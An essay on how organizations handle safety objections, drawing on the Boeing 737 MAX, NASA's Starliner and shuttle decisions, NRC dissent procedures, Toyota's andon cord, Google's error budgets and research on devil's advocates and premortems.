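*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when the plane's flight-control software activated unexpectedly. The pilot judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. Several authorized representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that anyone had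 told the FAA.

In December 2015, three years before the first crash, a Boeing engineer e-mailed other engineers on the program to ask whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. It was the right question, but they were satisfied because Boeing had classed such a failure as one that pilots could handle. That classification depended on the assumption about reaction times, which the simulator test had already put in doubt. Nobody presented the question and the test result together to someone who could order a redesign.

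The committee also obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the authorized representatives who answered, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about consequences if they reported it. The survey doesn't show that pressure led anyone to approve an unsafe part, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. But the FAA relied on these employees to report problems, so it had much less reason to be reassured when they reported none.

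Other objections did reach Boeing managers with power over the plan, but the managers turned them down. Curtis Ewbank, an engineer who had worked on the MAX cockpit, said in a 2019 internal complaint that managers had rejected a backup system for checking airspeed because of its cost and the extra pilot training it might require. The same managers were responsible for keeping costs and training down, since Boeing was selling the MAX partly on the promise that 737 pilots would need no simulator training. Ewbank thought the system might have helped prevent the two MAX crashes, but he made the complaint after both had happened.

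Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the MAX, wrote to the head of the 737 program in June 2018. He said that exhausted workers were making mistakes and asked him to shut down the production line temporarily. The two men met, and the line kept running. The program head had received the full warning, so it was overridden rather than lost. Investigators blamed the crashes mainly on the design of MCAS, pilot training and, in the Indonesian case, a badly calibrated replacement sensor, which leaves open whether Pierson was right about the factory.

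Boeing told the committee that it had learned hard lessons from the accidents and its own mistakes, and had made fundamental changes. One change was to reorganize the unit that supervises the authorized representatives, so that other managers would have less power over them.

Congress then ordered an expert panel to examine the result. The panel found a gap between what senior managers said about safety and what the workforce believed (Koenig, 2024, *Boeing safety ‘disconnect’ ripped in scathing report*). It thought Boeing's reorganization had made it harder to pressure the representatives, but managers could still affect their pay and furlough ranking. Employees were also confused about which reporting system to use for which concern, and some doubted that the systems would protect them. Adding channels can therefore lead to more objections being sent to the wrong one. Boeing said it would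 study the findings and still had more work to do.

### Starliner and the capsule that came home empty

NASA's handling of Boeing's Starliner capsule in 2024 shows an objection getting through, but it took most of the summer. Two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, took off on June 5 for a test flight planned for eight to 14 days. As they approached the International Space Station, five thrusters failed, and for a while the capsule could not move forward. Controllers and crew got four of them working again, and the capsule docked. NASA then had to choose between bringing the astronauts home in Starliner and keeping them on the station until they could return in a SpaceX Dragon.

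In February 2026 NASA released a 312-page investigation of the flight. The Space Review's *We failed them* reports that the investigators interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to line engineers, about how the organization had worked. The interviewees already knew the flight's outcome, a usual weakness of such interviews, but their accounts show in unusual detail where objections stalled.

NASA was buying flights on Starliner as a service and left most of the development to Boeing. Zimmerman's *NASA on Starliner* quotes the investigators' report, which states that the agreements prohibited NASA's teams from giving feedback in key design phases or insisting that Boeing resolve the feedback they did give. A NASA engineer who saw a problem therefore had no effective way to get it fixed. Tests before the capsule's first flight, in 2019, showed that its thrusters might get hotter than the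 limits engineers had qualified them for, and some thrusters failed on both uncrewed flights. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight anyway, and the investigators concluded that this had in effect misdescribed how severe the danger was. Anyone who relied on that description would have thought the risk they were approving was smaller than it was.

NASA's managers also had a stake in the answer. The agency wanted two American companies able to carry astronauts, so that it could still fly them if one company had a problem. Roulette, reporting for Reuters, quotes the investigators as describing a "reluctance to challenge Boeing's interpretations", which came partly from fear that the company would leave the program. According to NASASpaceflight (2026), witnesses routinely said that managers of the Commercial Crew Program, the NASA office in charge of these flights, believed they could succeed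 only if Starliner launched. The schedule added to the pressure. Launch dates kept slipping, and in the five years before the flight, the program spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch.

#### The summer in orbit

While the capsule was docked, program and Boeing team leaders kept saying that they were ready to bring the crew home in it. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) reproduces an extract on how this affected the staff. Many thought the leaders had made up their minds before hearing all the views. "People said, 'Why bother?'" one interviewee recalled, because the man in charge was driving in one direction. Another compared disagreeing to "pushing a rock uphill". This sense of futility, which a quarter of Milliken's interviewees also described, did not depend on threats.

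Those who did speak up had trouble getting an answer. Compliance Podcast Network's *The Starliner, Culture and Compliance* notes that managers labeled some questions "too detailed" or "out of scope", and no procedure ensured that anyone dealt with them elsewhere. Interviewees also suspected that others were filtering the data they received. The mission team published no agendas for its meetings, so people went to all of them in case one decided the crew's return. That left them too little time for the analysis the meetings were supposed to discuss.

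Some of the staff felt that they had to show Starliner was unsafe, instead of Boeing having to show it was safe. Clark (2025) reports in *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* that Charlie Precourt, a former shuttle commander on the safety panel, later distinguished between two approaches. NASA could work toward proof that Starliner was safe, or it could treat Starliner as off limits unless engineers could ensure that the failures would not happen again on the way down. Precourt thought the second approach was right, but many people at NASA believed they were following the first. Under the second, the crew would have gone home on Dragon by default, and anyone who wanted to use Starliner would have had to prove it was safe.

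The investigators suggest that experienced managers favored bringing the crew home on Starliner partly because several of them had worked on the shuttle. Shuttle crews often had no safe place to wait and no other vehicle to bring them home, so accepting some risk on the return was unavoidable. Starliner's crew could wait safely on the space station and return on a Dragon. Waiting kept Wilmore and Williams in orbit for many more months and took two other astronauts off the Dragon flight, but two deaths would have been far worse, so even a fairly low chance of losing the capsule justified waiting.

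#### How the objection got through

NASA had a formal procedure for dissent, but it was little help during these weeks. In August 2024, officials said there was no decision yet and therefore nothing to dissent from, according to The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024). A procedure that starts only after a decision does not protect someone who thinks the discussion is heading the wrong way. Russ DeLoach, NASA's safety chief, said at the same briefing that he had been very focused on fighting silence, even if that slowed things down, and that most people wanted a little more work before deciding.

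The objection had stalled at the mission team, where the program's managers were strongest. It got past them because some doubters worked in parts of NASA outside the program, including the space station office, flight operations and the technical authorities. According to the extract Roberto reproduces, these doubters felt undervalued or ignored, and it took "governance intervention" to get more data analyzed before the final decision. Discussions improved later in the mission, after Boeing changed some key people on its team and those involved recognized that senior leaders should have done more to keep the debate respectful.

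Ground tests showed that a Teflon part in the thrusters swelled when hot and blocked the flow of propellant. Engineers still could not predict how much use would make a thruster fail on the way home. On August 24, NASA's leaders decided to bring Starliner back without its crew.

Officials said the decision was unanimous. Steve Stich, who managed the Commercial Crew Program, described a tense technical discussion but said he would not call it a yelling and screaming kind of meeting. Interviewees told the investigators about plenty of yelling. Both accounts may be accurate, since the interviewees placed the worst meetings early in the mission and Stich was talking about the decision at the end. But the unanimous vote at the end of August is very weak evidence of how hard it was to disagree in June.

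#### A safe landing and a hard verdict

Starliner landed safely in New Mexico on September 7, 2024. Stich admitted that it was hard to watch a successful landing without the crew on board, though he thought NASA had made the right choice. One thruster on the crew module failed during the descent, leaving a single backup for that direction of movement. The investigators wrote that losing the backup as well would have killed anyone on board. The landing was therefore a closer call than it looked, though this doesn't mean that a crew would probably have died. The safe outcome alone doesn't show that the objectors needlessly kept two people in space for months.

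For a long time, outsiders saw few signs of the trouble inside. *Watchdog panel’s annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue* reported in early 2025 that the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had commended NASA's handling of the Starliner mission. By December the panel was criticizing NASA for taking far too long to make clear who owned the risk and who had the authority to decide. It traced much of this to NASA's failure to declare a mishap or a serious close call soon after docking. A declaration would have brought in the safety office and investigators from outside the program. Instead, the program at first investigated itself, and concern for its reputation influenced the decision not to declare a mishap. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* reported a 21-month delay in classifying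 the flight as a serious mishap and attributed delays in key steps to ambiguous rules.

NASA accepted the investigation as final and admitted that it had let its goal of having two providers influence engineering and operational decisions. Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator after the flight, said leadership had failed at several levels, up to the administrator at the time. Boeing thanked NASA for the investigation and said it had made significant cultural changes and substantial progress on the technical faults. The company did not answer the criticisms of its managers individually.

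Zimmerman disputes that NASA's hands-off contract was to blame, because SpaceX had the same freedom and built a capsule that works. That is a good argument that the contract isn't the whole explanation. But a hands-off contract does the most damage when the contractor is making mistakes, because that is when the customer's engineers most need a way to object. The inspector general adds that NASA was overconfident in Boeing at the start because of the company's long experience in spaceflight, and accepted unrealistic schedules.

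Some of the repairs address how objections travel upward. Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026) reports that NASA has clarified who is responsible for what during a mission, and that Boeing's mission managers now work directly with NASA's. The next flight will carry no crew, and as of September 2026 NASA expected it in December or January, according to CBS News' *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight after astronauts got stuck* (2026). Astronauts will not fly on Starliner again until 2028.

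## Independent authority, vetoes and recorded dissent

Some of NASA's technical authorities, who do not report to the managers of the projects they review, doubted that Starliner should bring its crew home. NASA created these posts after the Columbia accident so that an engineer's objection would not depend on the goodwill of a manager with a launch date to meet. Other organizations have tried to do the same with appeal panels, cords that production-line workers pull to signal a problem, and automatic limits on software releases. All of these give an objection some force, but they differ in whether work continues while people argue.

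### NASA's technical authorities

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent authority, funded directly by headquarters, that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and every waiver to them. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023), a seminar for engineers at NASA's Goddard center, recounts that NASA first planned to give warrants to individual experts, following the Navy's example. It later moved closer to Goddard's existing system, in which engineering and safety staff work alongside projects every day but have separate funding and a separate line of appeal.

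NASA's *NPR 7120.5F*, the current rulebook for spaceflight projects, assigns engineering, safety and health to separate technical authorities. They sit on a project's boards, but managers outside the project sign their performance appraisals. As described earlier, they must agree before a project accepts a risk to human safety. The same rule applies to risks to the mission's success, and the safety organization must accept any risk to valuable hardware.

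This puts the burden of proof on the project. The manager must convince someone who gains nothing from an on-time launch, and nobody has to prove that her plan is dangerous. On the night before Challenger's launch, a similar rule would have required Mulloy to persuade an engineer outside the booster program that the cold joint was safe.

The independence is incomplete, though. A project manager has to agree to the appointment of her project's engineering authority, so she can presumably keep out somebody known for saying no. She may also "proceed at risk" while a disagreement with a technical authority is escalated, as long as the next level of management on both sides knows. According to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* (2007), a set of training slides, they are told because they will have to judge the dispute and should know beforehand that the work is going ahead.

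Proceeding at risk makes sense when the project can undo the step. If a manager builds a bracket over her chief engineer's objection and the Administrator later sides with the engineer, NASA has wasted only a bracket, whereas it cannot undo a launch. NASA wants people to settle disputes before the step "whenever possible", but its clause on proceeding at risk doesn't distinguish reversible steps from irreversible ones. The separate requirement for concurrence on safety risks probably prevents the worst uses of that clause, though NASA would do better to state the distinction explicitly.

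A technical authority also can't block the head of NASA, the Administrator, who delegates all technical authority and hears the final appeals. In practice, a technical authority can veto project managers' decisions, but its objections serve only as strong advice to the Administrator.

According to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQ’s*, the agency's early rules also let the safety chief suspend any operation in an extreme case that put people, property or the mission at unacceptable risk, whether or not anybody had filed a dissent. A suspension works faster than an appeal because it stops the work before people debate the risk.

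### Filing a dissent

Few NASA engineers are technical authorities, but the others can file a Formal Dissent, which NASA called a Dissenting Opinion until 2020. NASA made the process uniform in March 2007 with *NPR 7120.5D*, and NASA's training slides listed the Challenger launch and the missing pictures of Columbia as reasons.

A team member who has heard a decision can agree, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and file a dissent. If she files one, she and the people she disagrees with write a joint memo listing the facts both sides accept, then each side's position, with its reasons, consequences and recommendation. Both sides approve the text and send it to the next level of management, and the level above that is also notified. In an emergency, they can present the case together orally and write it up afterward. The dissenter receives the manager's decision, which is also kept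 in the project's records. If she is still dissatisfied, she can appeal level by level to the Administrator.

The joint memo is probably the best part of the process. NASA explained in its early guidance that writing things down makes a dispute less personal and sometimes ends it before anyone has to escalate. The memo also prevents the gradual softening described earlier, because the engineer has to approve the wording that goes to leadership. On the eve of the Challenger launch, a list of agreed facts would have had to include that no full booster joint had ever been fired at the forecast temperature. Neither side disputed this, but the argument never centered on it.

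NASA sets no deadline for an answer, though the director of a NASA center can ask for the matter to reach top leadership faster. The Starliner debate showed a bigger weakness, which is that the process normally begins only after a decision. The early guidance told staff to raise concerns while the team was still deliberating, but an engineer who does that has no right to a written answer.

Goddard's process also moves the burden of proof back to the objector. According to Hyde and colleagues, it is "data-driven" and the dissenter has to bring a well-supported argument. That is reasonable for a dispute about a design with years of test results behind it, but it would have worked against Boisjoly, who had been asking for data for months. A dissenter should be able to argue that the data are missing and that someone should collect them before the launch.

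Hyde and colleagues use the word "churn" for disputes that drag on outside the dissent process. Sometimes the threat of filing a dissent is enough to hold up a decision, which gives the objector an unofficial veto without having to make a case. Sometimes a dissenter keeps arguing after a senior manager has given an answer. Most often, managers have accepted a risk and people still strongly disagree, but nobody files a dissent.

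At Goddard, the usual problem seems to be too few formal dissents. NASA may have contributed to this by warning staff in early training material that a Dissenting Opinion "is a big deal". The warning is true and discourages trivial complaints, but it also makes a nervous engineer feel that filing one would be making a scene. When an engineer raises the same complaint for the third time, a manager can ask for a formal dissent and offer to help write the memo.

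### The 2006 launch of Discovery

In June 2006, before NASA had these uniform rules, its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Chris Scolese, both voted "no go" at the readiness review for the shuttle Discovery. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*, NASA had never before launched a shuttle after its safety office and chief engineer found the risk unacceptable.

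They objected to 37 small foam ramps on the fuel tank, which kept ice from forming on metal brackets. The largest piece known to have come off one of these ramps weighed 0.121 pounds, compared with 1.67 pounds for the piece that doomed Columbia. But studies suggested that larger pieces could well come off and might do catastrophic damage to the heat shield. Some engineers wanted to hold the flight and redesign the ramps, but most managers preferred to fly and make the change two or three missions later. Engineers had just removed a larger ramp that had shed a one-pound chunk on the previous flight, and many of these managers wanted to test that change in flight before making another major one.

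O'Connor voted no partly to make sure Griffin made the decision, which he did after two days of discussions. O'Connor and Scolese then signed the certificate of flight readiness, but both crossed out the words "I concur with proceeding with this mission" and wrote notes. Scolese wrote that he remained "no go" because NASA might lose the shuttle, but would not appeal because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station. O'Connor's note was similar. He thought the risk of losing the shuttle was unacceptable but the risk of losing the crew was acceptable.

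The two officials could separate the risk to the crew from the risk to the shuttle because foam damage to the heat shield is harmless in orbit and becomes deadly only during reentry. If an inspection in orbit found a hole, the astronauts could stay on the station until another shuttle came for them. Both officials accepted this plan for protecting the crew, so Griffin overrode them only on the danger to the shuttle.

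How much this helps depends on how well the rescue would work. Suppose, as before, that losing a shuttle and its crew is as bad as losing 1,000 successful flights, with the crew accounting for 960 and the vehicle for 40. If the chance of a fatal hole is 1 in 100, launching without a shelter has an expected loss of 10 flights, against a gain of about one. If the shelter and rescue would save the crew 95% of the time, the expected loss falls to 0.88 flights, and the launch is just worthwhile. At 90%, the expected loss is 1.36 flights, and NASA should wait. The rescue shuttle would also have taken off with the same kind of ramps on its tank, so nobody could treat the rescue as certain.

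The numbers are invented, but they illustrate what Griffin needed to know. He was in a good position to know it because the objectors told him their views directly. Everyone agreed that the ramps were dangerous. They disagreed mainly about whether to risk an expensive machine, which is a value judgment that belongs to the head of the agency. Delay was also risky because it would have squeezed the remaining flights into less time before the shuttle's planned retirement in 2010.

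The astronauts publicly supported the launch. Their support deserves some weight because they were taking the risk, but an astronaut who objects in public may never fly again.

Robert Lund at Thiokol and O'Connor both first opposed a launch and later accepted it on paper. Lund gave up his technical judgment under pressure from his own superiors, who had heard the engineers object. Thiokol then recommended launching, and the top NASA officials who made the final decision never learned that the company's engineers were still opposed. O'Connor kept his "no go" in writing, and Griffin had to take responsibility for the decision. To judge whether its reviewers are still independent, an organization could check whether they ever sign as O'Connor did, with their objection on record.

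Discovery took off on July 4 and landed safely 13 days later. A safe landing is only weak evidence that Griffin was right. His decision is defensible because he could have justified it just as well if the foam had made a hole in the shuttle, since the crew would have waited on the station.

It is less clear that the decision would satisfy NASA's current rules, which require the safety organization to agree that a risk to valuable hardware is acceptable, because O'Connor did not agree. An Administrator could presumably still settle the matter on appeal, but the rules' wording suggests a firmer veto than NASA's safety chief had in 2006.

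### Dissent at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's nuclear power plants, has two formal procedures for dissent. An employee who helps write or review a document can refuse to concur with it while it is still a draft. Once the agency has adopted a position, any employee or contractor can challenge it by filing a differing professional opinion.

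Under the differing professional opinion process in NRC (2023), the head of the relevant office consults the person who filed and sets up a panel of employees who know the subject. The panel reports to the office head, who gives the filer a written decision with reasons and sets completion dates for any follow-up work. The filer can appeal to the agency's top manager or, in some cases, to the Commission itself. A manager can stand in for a filer who would rather not receive the decision in person, and a contractor can ask for extra money to prepare the case.

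Under the 2023 rules, the agency aimed to decide within 135 business days and to settle an appeal within another 77, about ten months in total. The procedure is thorough but too slow to stop something happening next week, so managers must also act if a filing seems to raise an immediate danger to the public.

The procedure can also correct excessive caution. In 2017 inspectors cited the Cooper nuclear plant in Nebraska for five violations, and an NRC employee filed a differing professional opinion arguing that the plant had broken no requirement. A three-person panel upheld the objection, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice*. The advocacy group usually criticizes the NRC for being too lenient, so its approval of this outcome carries some weight.

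Very few people use either procedure. The NRC makes thousands of decisions a year, and Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) puts the number of formal cases at about ten a year or fewer. The count alone doesn't show whether staff settle nearly everything informally, which would be healthy, or are afraid to file, which would be alarming.

Staff surveys suggest that fear is at least part of the explanation. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) draws on an internal study of reprisals that Lochbaum obtained. In the agency's 2015 survey, 68% of employees agreed that they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, and 77% agreed that it was safe to speak up. One in five had heard of somebody who got a negative reaction in the past year after raising a differing view. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission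 and Safety Culture*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, cites surveys in which only 15% of staff were willing to use the differing professional opinion program for a safety concern, and 53% thought their co-workers would not use non-concurrence.

These general surveys usually reached nearly 80% of the staff, but the surveys of people who had filed were very small. In 2016 every respondent reported a negative consequence, though Lochbaum notes that there may have been only one respondent. The study also found that there may have been five reports of reprisal in three years. Even a few cases could deter many others from raising concerns. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) quotes an earlier NRC report as saying that the mere perception of consequences can have this effect.

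#### The faster procedure of 2026

In March 2026 the NRC cut its target times drastically:

| Procedure | Earlier time, in business days | Target since March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-concurrence | 59 on average | 11 to 15 |
| Differing professional opinion | 135 as a goal, often missed | 11 to 21 |

In the 2024 ADVANCE Act, Congress had told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to keep any delay in proportion to the dispute's safety significance, and an executive order had called for efficiency more generally. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) had also recommended faster decisions and ways to settle a case without escalating it. Mike King, the NRC's top manager, told Nuclear News that many of the slow cases were "not all that safety significant".

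Some of the saving comes from changes that should do no harm. The agency now assigns people to a case full time instead of having them fit it around their ordinary work, and it checks whether it has already answered the same question. It also uses a new screening tool to rank cases by safety significance and gives the important ones more resources.

Scaling the effort to the stakes is right in principle, but the dissenter and the agency often disagree about how significant the problem is. Before Columbia, NASA's managers had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem, so they would have ranked a dissent about foam low. It would help to let the dissenter challenge the ranking before the agency uses it to decide how thoroughly to investigate.

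King expects the reviews to be as thorough as before, but there is little evidence so far on whether they will be. The agency had tried the new process on two non-concurrences, which took 7.5 business days on average, and the article mentions no trial with a differing professional opinion. A panel can check someone's reasoning in three weeks, but that is probably too short if the question needs a new experiment. On the other hand, an engineer who waits six months for an answer may find the plant already running.

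Recorded dissent can also reach an organization's top decision-makers and be overruled. In a paper proposing changes to reactor inspections, NRC staff told the Commission that they had considered a non-concurrence about the criteria for deciding which findings are more than minor. According to *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026), the Commission approved the changes, including the criteria, on March 25, 2026, but the commissioners had at least been informed that someone who knew the work disagreed.

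### Stopping the work first

In most of the procedures described so far, an objector asks someone more senior to stop the work. A few organizations let the objector stop it herself. The best-known example is Toyota, which has a cord above its assembly lines for this purpose.

A worker who sees a defect pulls a cord, which turns on a light and plays a tune to call a team leader. The line keeps moving while they try to fix the problem. If they fix it before the car reaches the end of the work station, usually within about a minute, the leader cancels the alarm. Otherwise that section of the line stops. Kazuhiro Mishina's 1992 Harvard case study of Toyota's plant in Kentucky reported that the average worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift, and that one of those pulls typically stopped the line.

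The cord works because pulling it is easy and a false alarm only means a short walk for the leader. A worker can therefore pull it on a slight suspicion, without anyone having to write a memo. Frequent use also makes pulling it ordinary, so someone who pulled it eleven times yesterday draws little attention by pulling it again today, unlike a NASA engineer filing her first Formal Dissent.

Many dangerous workplaces have a version of this called *stop-work authority*, which lets any worker halt a job that looks unsafe. The US Department of Energy, for example, requires its contractors to let workers stop work when they discover an imminent danger. The worker doesn't have to make a written case first, and a supervisor has to deal with the hazard before the job restarts.

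Stop-work authority fails when people don't recognize the danger. Everyone on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had the right to stop the job. On April 20, 2010, a test of whether the well was sealed gave a pressure reading that should have worried the crew. They wrongly decided it had a harmless explanation and carried on. The well blew out that night and killed 11 people. A fixed rule, such as "any unexplained pressure stops the job", would have required less judgment from the crew.

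### Google's error budgets

Google has a fixed rule of this kind for software, which its engineers described in *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book on how the company keeps its services running. Developers want to release new features quickly, but the engineers who maintain a service would prefer fewer releases because each one may break something. The two groups used to negotiate over each launch, and the outcome depended a good deal on who argued better.

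To avoid this, they agree on a target beforehand. If a service should work 99.9% of the time, it may fail for 0.1% of the 43,200 minutes in thirty days, or about 43 minutes. This allowance is the *error budget*. While some of it remains, developers can release as they like. A bad release that takes the service down for 20 minutes uses nearly half of it. When the budget runs out, releases stop, except for urgent fixes, until the service is back within its target.

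With an error budget, nobody has to find the courage to object, and developers have their own reason to test carefully. The budget also restrains the reliability engineers, who have no grounds for blocking a release just because it makes them uneasy if the service has hardly failed all month. *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018), written by Google engineers, gives a sample policy that sends disputes about the calculation to the chief technology officer, so a leader can still override the rule but has to do it openly and by name.

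The budget's weakness is that it reflects only what the organization measures. A service can be up 100% of the time while leaking its users' private messages, and the budget would show no problem. Managers can also loosen the target when it becomes inconvenient.

Error budgets also work only when failures are frequent and small. If NASA had allowed itself one lost shuttle per 1,000 flights, its budget would have been untouched until Challenger broke apart, and then far exceeded. For rare disasters, an organization has to set the budget for warning signs instead. Seven of the 24 flights before Challenger came back with damaged O-rings, which would have exhausted almost any sensible allowance for a seal that was never supposed to be damaged.

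The next table compares how these procedures treat the work while a dispute is open.

| Procedure | Who can start it | Who settles it | The work in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA technical concurrence | The project, which has to ask for it | Technical authorities, then the Administrator | Waits for approval, in principle |
| NASA Formal Dissent | Any team member | Managers, level by level | Can continue |
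| NRC non-concurrence | Staff who write or review the draft | Managers responsible for it | The draft usually waits |
| NRC differing professional opinion | Any employee or contractor | Office head, after a panel reports | The existing position stands |
| Toyota's cord | Any worker on the line | Team leader | Stops within about a minute |
| Error budget | Nobody, since it is automatic | A policy agreed beforehand | Releases stop |

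The last column matters most when time is short. If work continues during the dispute, a manager can win by delaying an answer, and if it stops, the objector can win by prolonging the dispute. An organization can address this by deciding whether work continues based on the possible harm. Work that could kill someone should wait for an answer, and work that could only waste money should continue.

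*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes combining several of these ideas in a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches human abilities. Technical staff could trigger an emergency pause, and the project could not enter its next stage without a safety case. Staff could also raise concerns through a dissent channel that had to resolve them, whereas many such channels only pass them on. A representative could speak for dissenters who wanted to stay anonymous. Nobody has tried this combination, and the hardest part would probably be deciding who may lift a pause.

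### Can an organization manufacture dissent?

If nobody objects to a plan, a leader can appoint a *devil's advocate* to argue against it. Goodin, a safety engineer at NASA, thinks safety engineers should play this part permanently. One advantage, in his view, is that people don't take the criticism personally because they know it is a role. He cites President Kennedy, who appointed two devil's advocates during the Cuban missile crisis after his advisers had hardly questioned the failed Bay of Pigs invasion.

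Experiments give this some support. In Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan's *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986), groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations on a business case than groups that simply sought consensus. The consensus groups were happier with their decisions and with each other, which may be why so many real meetings seek consensus.

A sincere dissenter seems to help a group more than an appointed one. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, compared groups containing a person who sincerely disagreed with groups in which someone had been asked to play devil's advocate. The advocate's group either didn't know what she really thought, knew she disagreed with the view she was arguing for, or knew she believed it. The sincere dissenter led people to produce more good solutions than the advocate did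 in any of these three conditions.

In the last version, the advocate believed what she was saying and still had less effect once she was playing a part. In a related study the same year, Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate tended to make people think up more arguments for what they already believed. Perhaps they felt that listening to the opposition was enough to deal with it. Goodin likes the fact that nobody takes a role personally, but that may also be why people don't take it seriously.

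These were laboratory groups with nothing at stake, and the researchers mostly counted and rated ideas, so they could not check whether anyone avoided a disaster. Still, the practical advice is easy to follow. If an engineer really thinks the plan is dangerous, the leader should have her make the case instead of giving it to a colleague who is good at debating. An appointed advocate is a substitute when no one sincerely objects.

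#### Imagining that the plan has failed

Another method, the *premortem*, gives the unpopular job of finding faults to the whole team instead of one person. In *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), the psychologist Gary Klein describes it as a meeting held before a project begins. The leader tells the team to imagine that the project has failed completely, and everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons why. Each person then reads out one reason at a time until the list is complete, and the leader uses it to strengthen the plan. The exercise makes finding faults a way to look clever, when it can look disloyal in an ordinary meeting.

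Klein and many writers since have claimed that this kind of imagining makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for an outcome. The claim goes back to *Back to the Future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989), but the study doesn't support it. The researchers asked people to explain events, and varied whether the event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain or only possible. People gave fuller explanations when they treated the event as certain, but whether it was in the past or the future made little difference. The researchers didn't measure whether the explanations were correct, which would have been impossible for imaginary events.

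In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 people review a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic, using methods such as a premortem, a critique or a list of pros and cons. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan more than the other methods did. That is useful if people start out too confident, as they usually do about their own plans, but the result doesn't show whether a premortem lowers confidence in bad plans more than in good ones.

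The evidence for premortems is thin, but they take perhaps an hour, so they don't need to help very often to be worth doing. They particularly suit problems like Columbia's, where several engineers had the same worry and each thought it was somebody else's place to raise it. A premortem won't make a leader act on the risks the team lists. Somebody has to be responsible for each item afterward, because a team can write down that the seal fails in the cold and still launch in the cold.

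### What a veto costs

A person with a veto can stop a disaster, but she can also stop nearly everything else, and her incentives favor blocking. She will have to explain herself to an inquiry if she approves a plan that kills someone, but she will probably never hear again about a good plan she blocked, because nobody finds out that it was good.

Suppose the bus-battery company gives a veto to a reviewer who would suffer a personal loss of 99 if she approved faulty packs, but gets only 0.1 in credit when good packs arrive on time. She would veto any plan with more than about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous (0.1/99.1), while the right threshold for the company is 1%. Even a plan that careful engineers have reviewed without objection has about a 0.45% chance of being dangerous. Each veto would look prudent, but she would veto every plan, including hundreds the company ought to approve.

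Removing the veto would fix this, but it would also bring back the problem the veto was meant to solve. A better answer is to make refusal take some work too. The firm can give the reviewer a deadline, after which the decision moves up a level. It can require her to write down what evidence would change her mind, so that the project team knows what it has to show. It can also test a sample of the plans she blocked to see whether the faults were really there, since otherwise it learns only about the plans she wrongly approved.

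A less obvious drawback is that other people may become less careful. If a manager and a reviewer each catch 70% of dangerous plans and work independently, only 9% get past both. But the manager may check less carefully once she knows the reviewer will look, and the reviewer may assume the manager would never send up a really bad plan. If each then catches only 45%, about 30% get past both, the same share the manager would have missed alone before there was a reviewer.

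NASA tries to prevent this by keeping the project manager responsible for safety whatever the technical authorities decide. The rule can't make a manager careful, but it stops her from using someone else's approval as an excuse. Asking her to write down her own estimate of the danger before she sees the reviewer's would do more, because it would soon show whether she had examined the danger herself.

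## What happens after an objection is overruled

Overruling a safety objection usually leads to no accident, whether or not the objection was right. The leader often faces a similar decision within weeks, and the earlier success looks like a reason to go ahead.

### How little one safe flight proves

Suppose an engineer thinks a seal has a 1-in-50 chance of destroying a spacecraft on each flight, and her manager thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000. Their director can't tell who is right, so he gives each of them a 50% chance of being right. The next flight lands safely. A safe landing was 98% likely if the engineer is right and 99.99% likely if the manager is, so by Bayes' rule the director should lower the probability that the engineer is right from 50% to 49.5%. After 24 safe flights, the probability is still 38%. It takes about 147 safe flights in a row to bring it down to 5%.

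Suppose inspectors find damage to the seal after that first landing. Such damage might turn up on 30% of flights if the engineer is right and on 1% if the manager is right. One safe landing with a damaged seal therefore raises the probability that the engineer is right from 50% to about 97%. This increase comes from the damage, since the safe landing itself is almost no evidence either way. If the director files the flight as a success, he will probably become more confident when he should be alarmed.

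### Normalization of deviance

*Normalization of deviance* is Vaughan's term for how people gradually come to accept something that breaks their own technical standards because accepting it before led to nothing terrible. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same process in the history of the O-rings before Challenger and the foam before Columbia.

The shuttle's designers had not expected hot gas to damage the rings or foam to hit the orbiter, and both problems violated the specifications. The first time each problem appeared, engineers analyzed the damage and concluded that the design could tolerate it. The board calls this first decision a turning point. From then on, engineers compared new damage with earlier damage instead of with the specification. They took similar damage as evidence that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. When the damage was worse but the shuttle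 still returned, they widened the range of damage they considered familiar.

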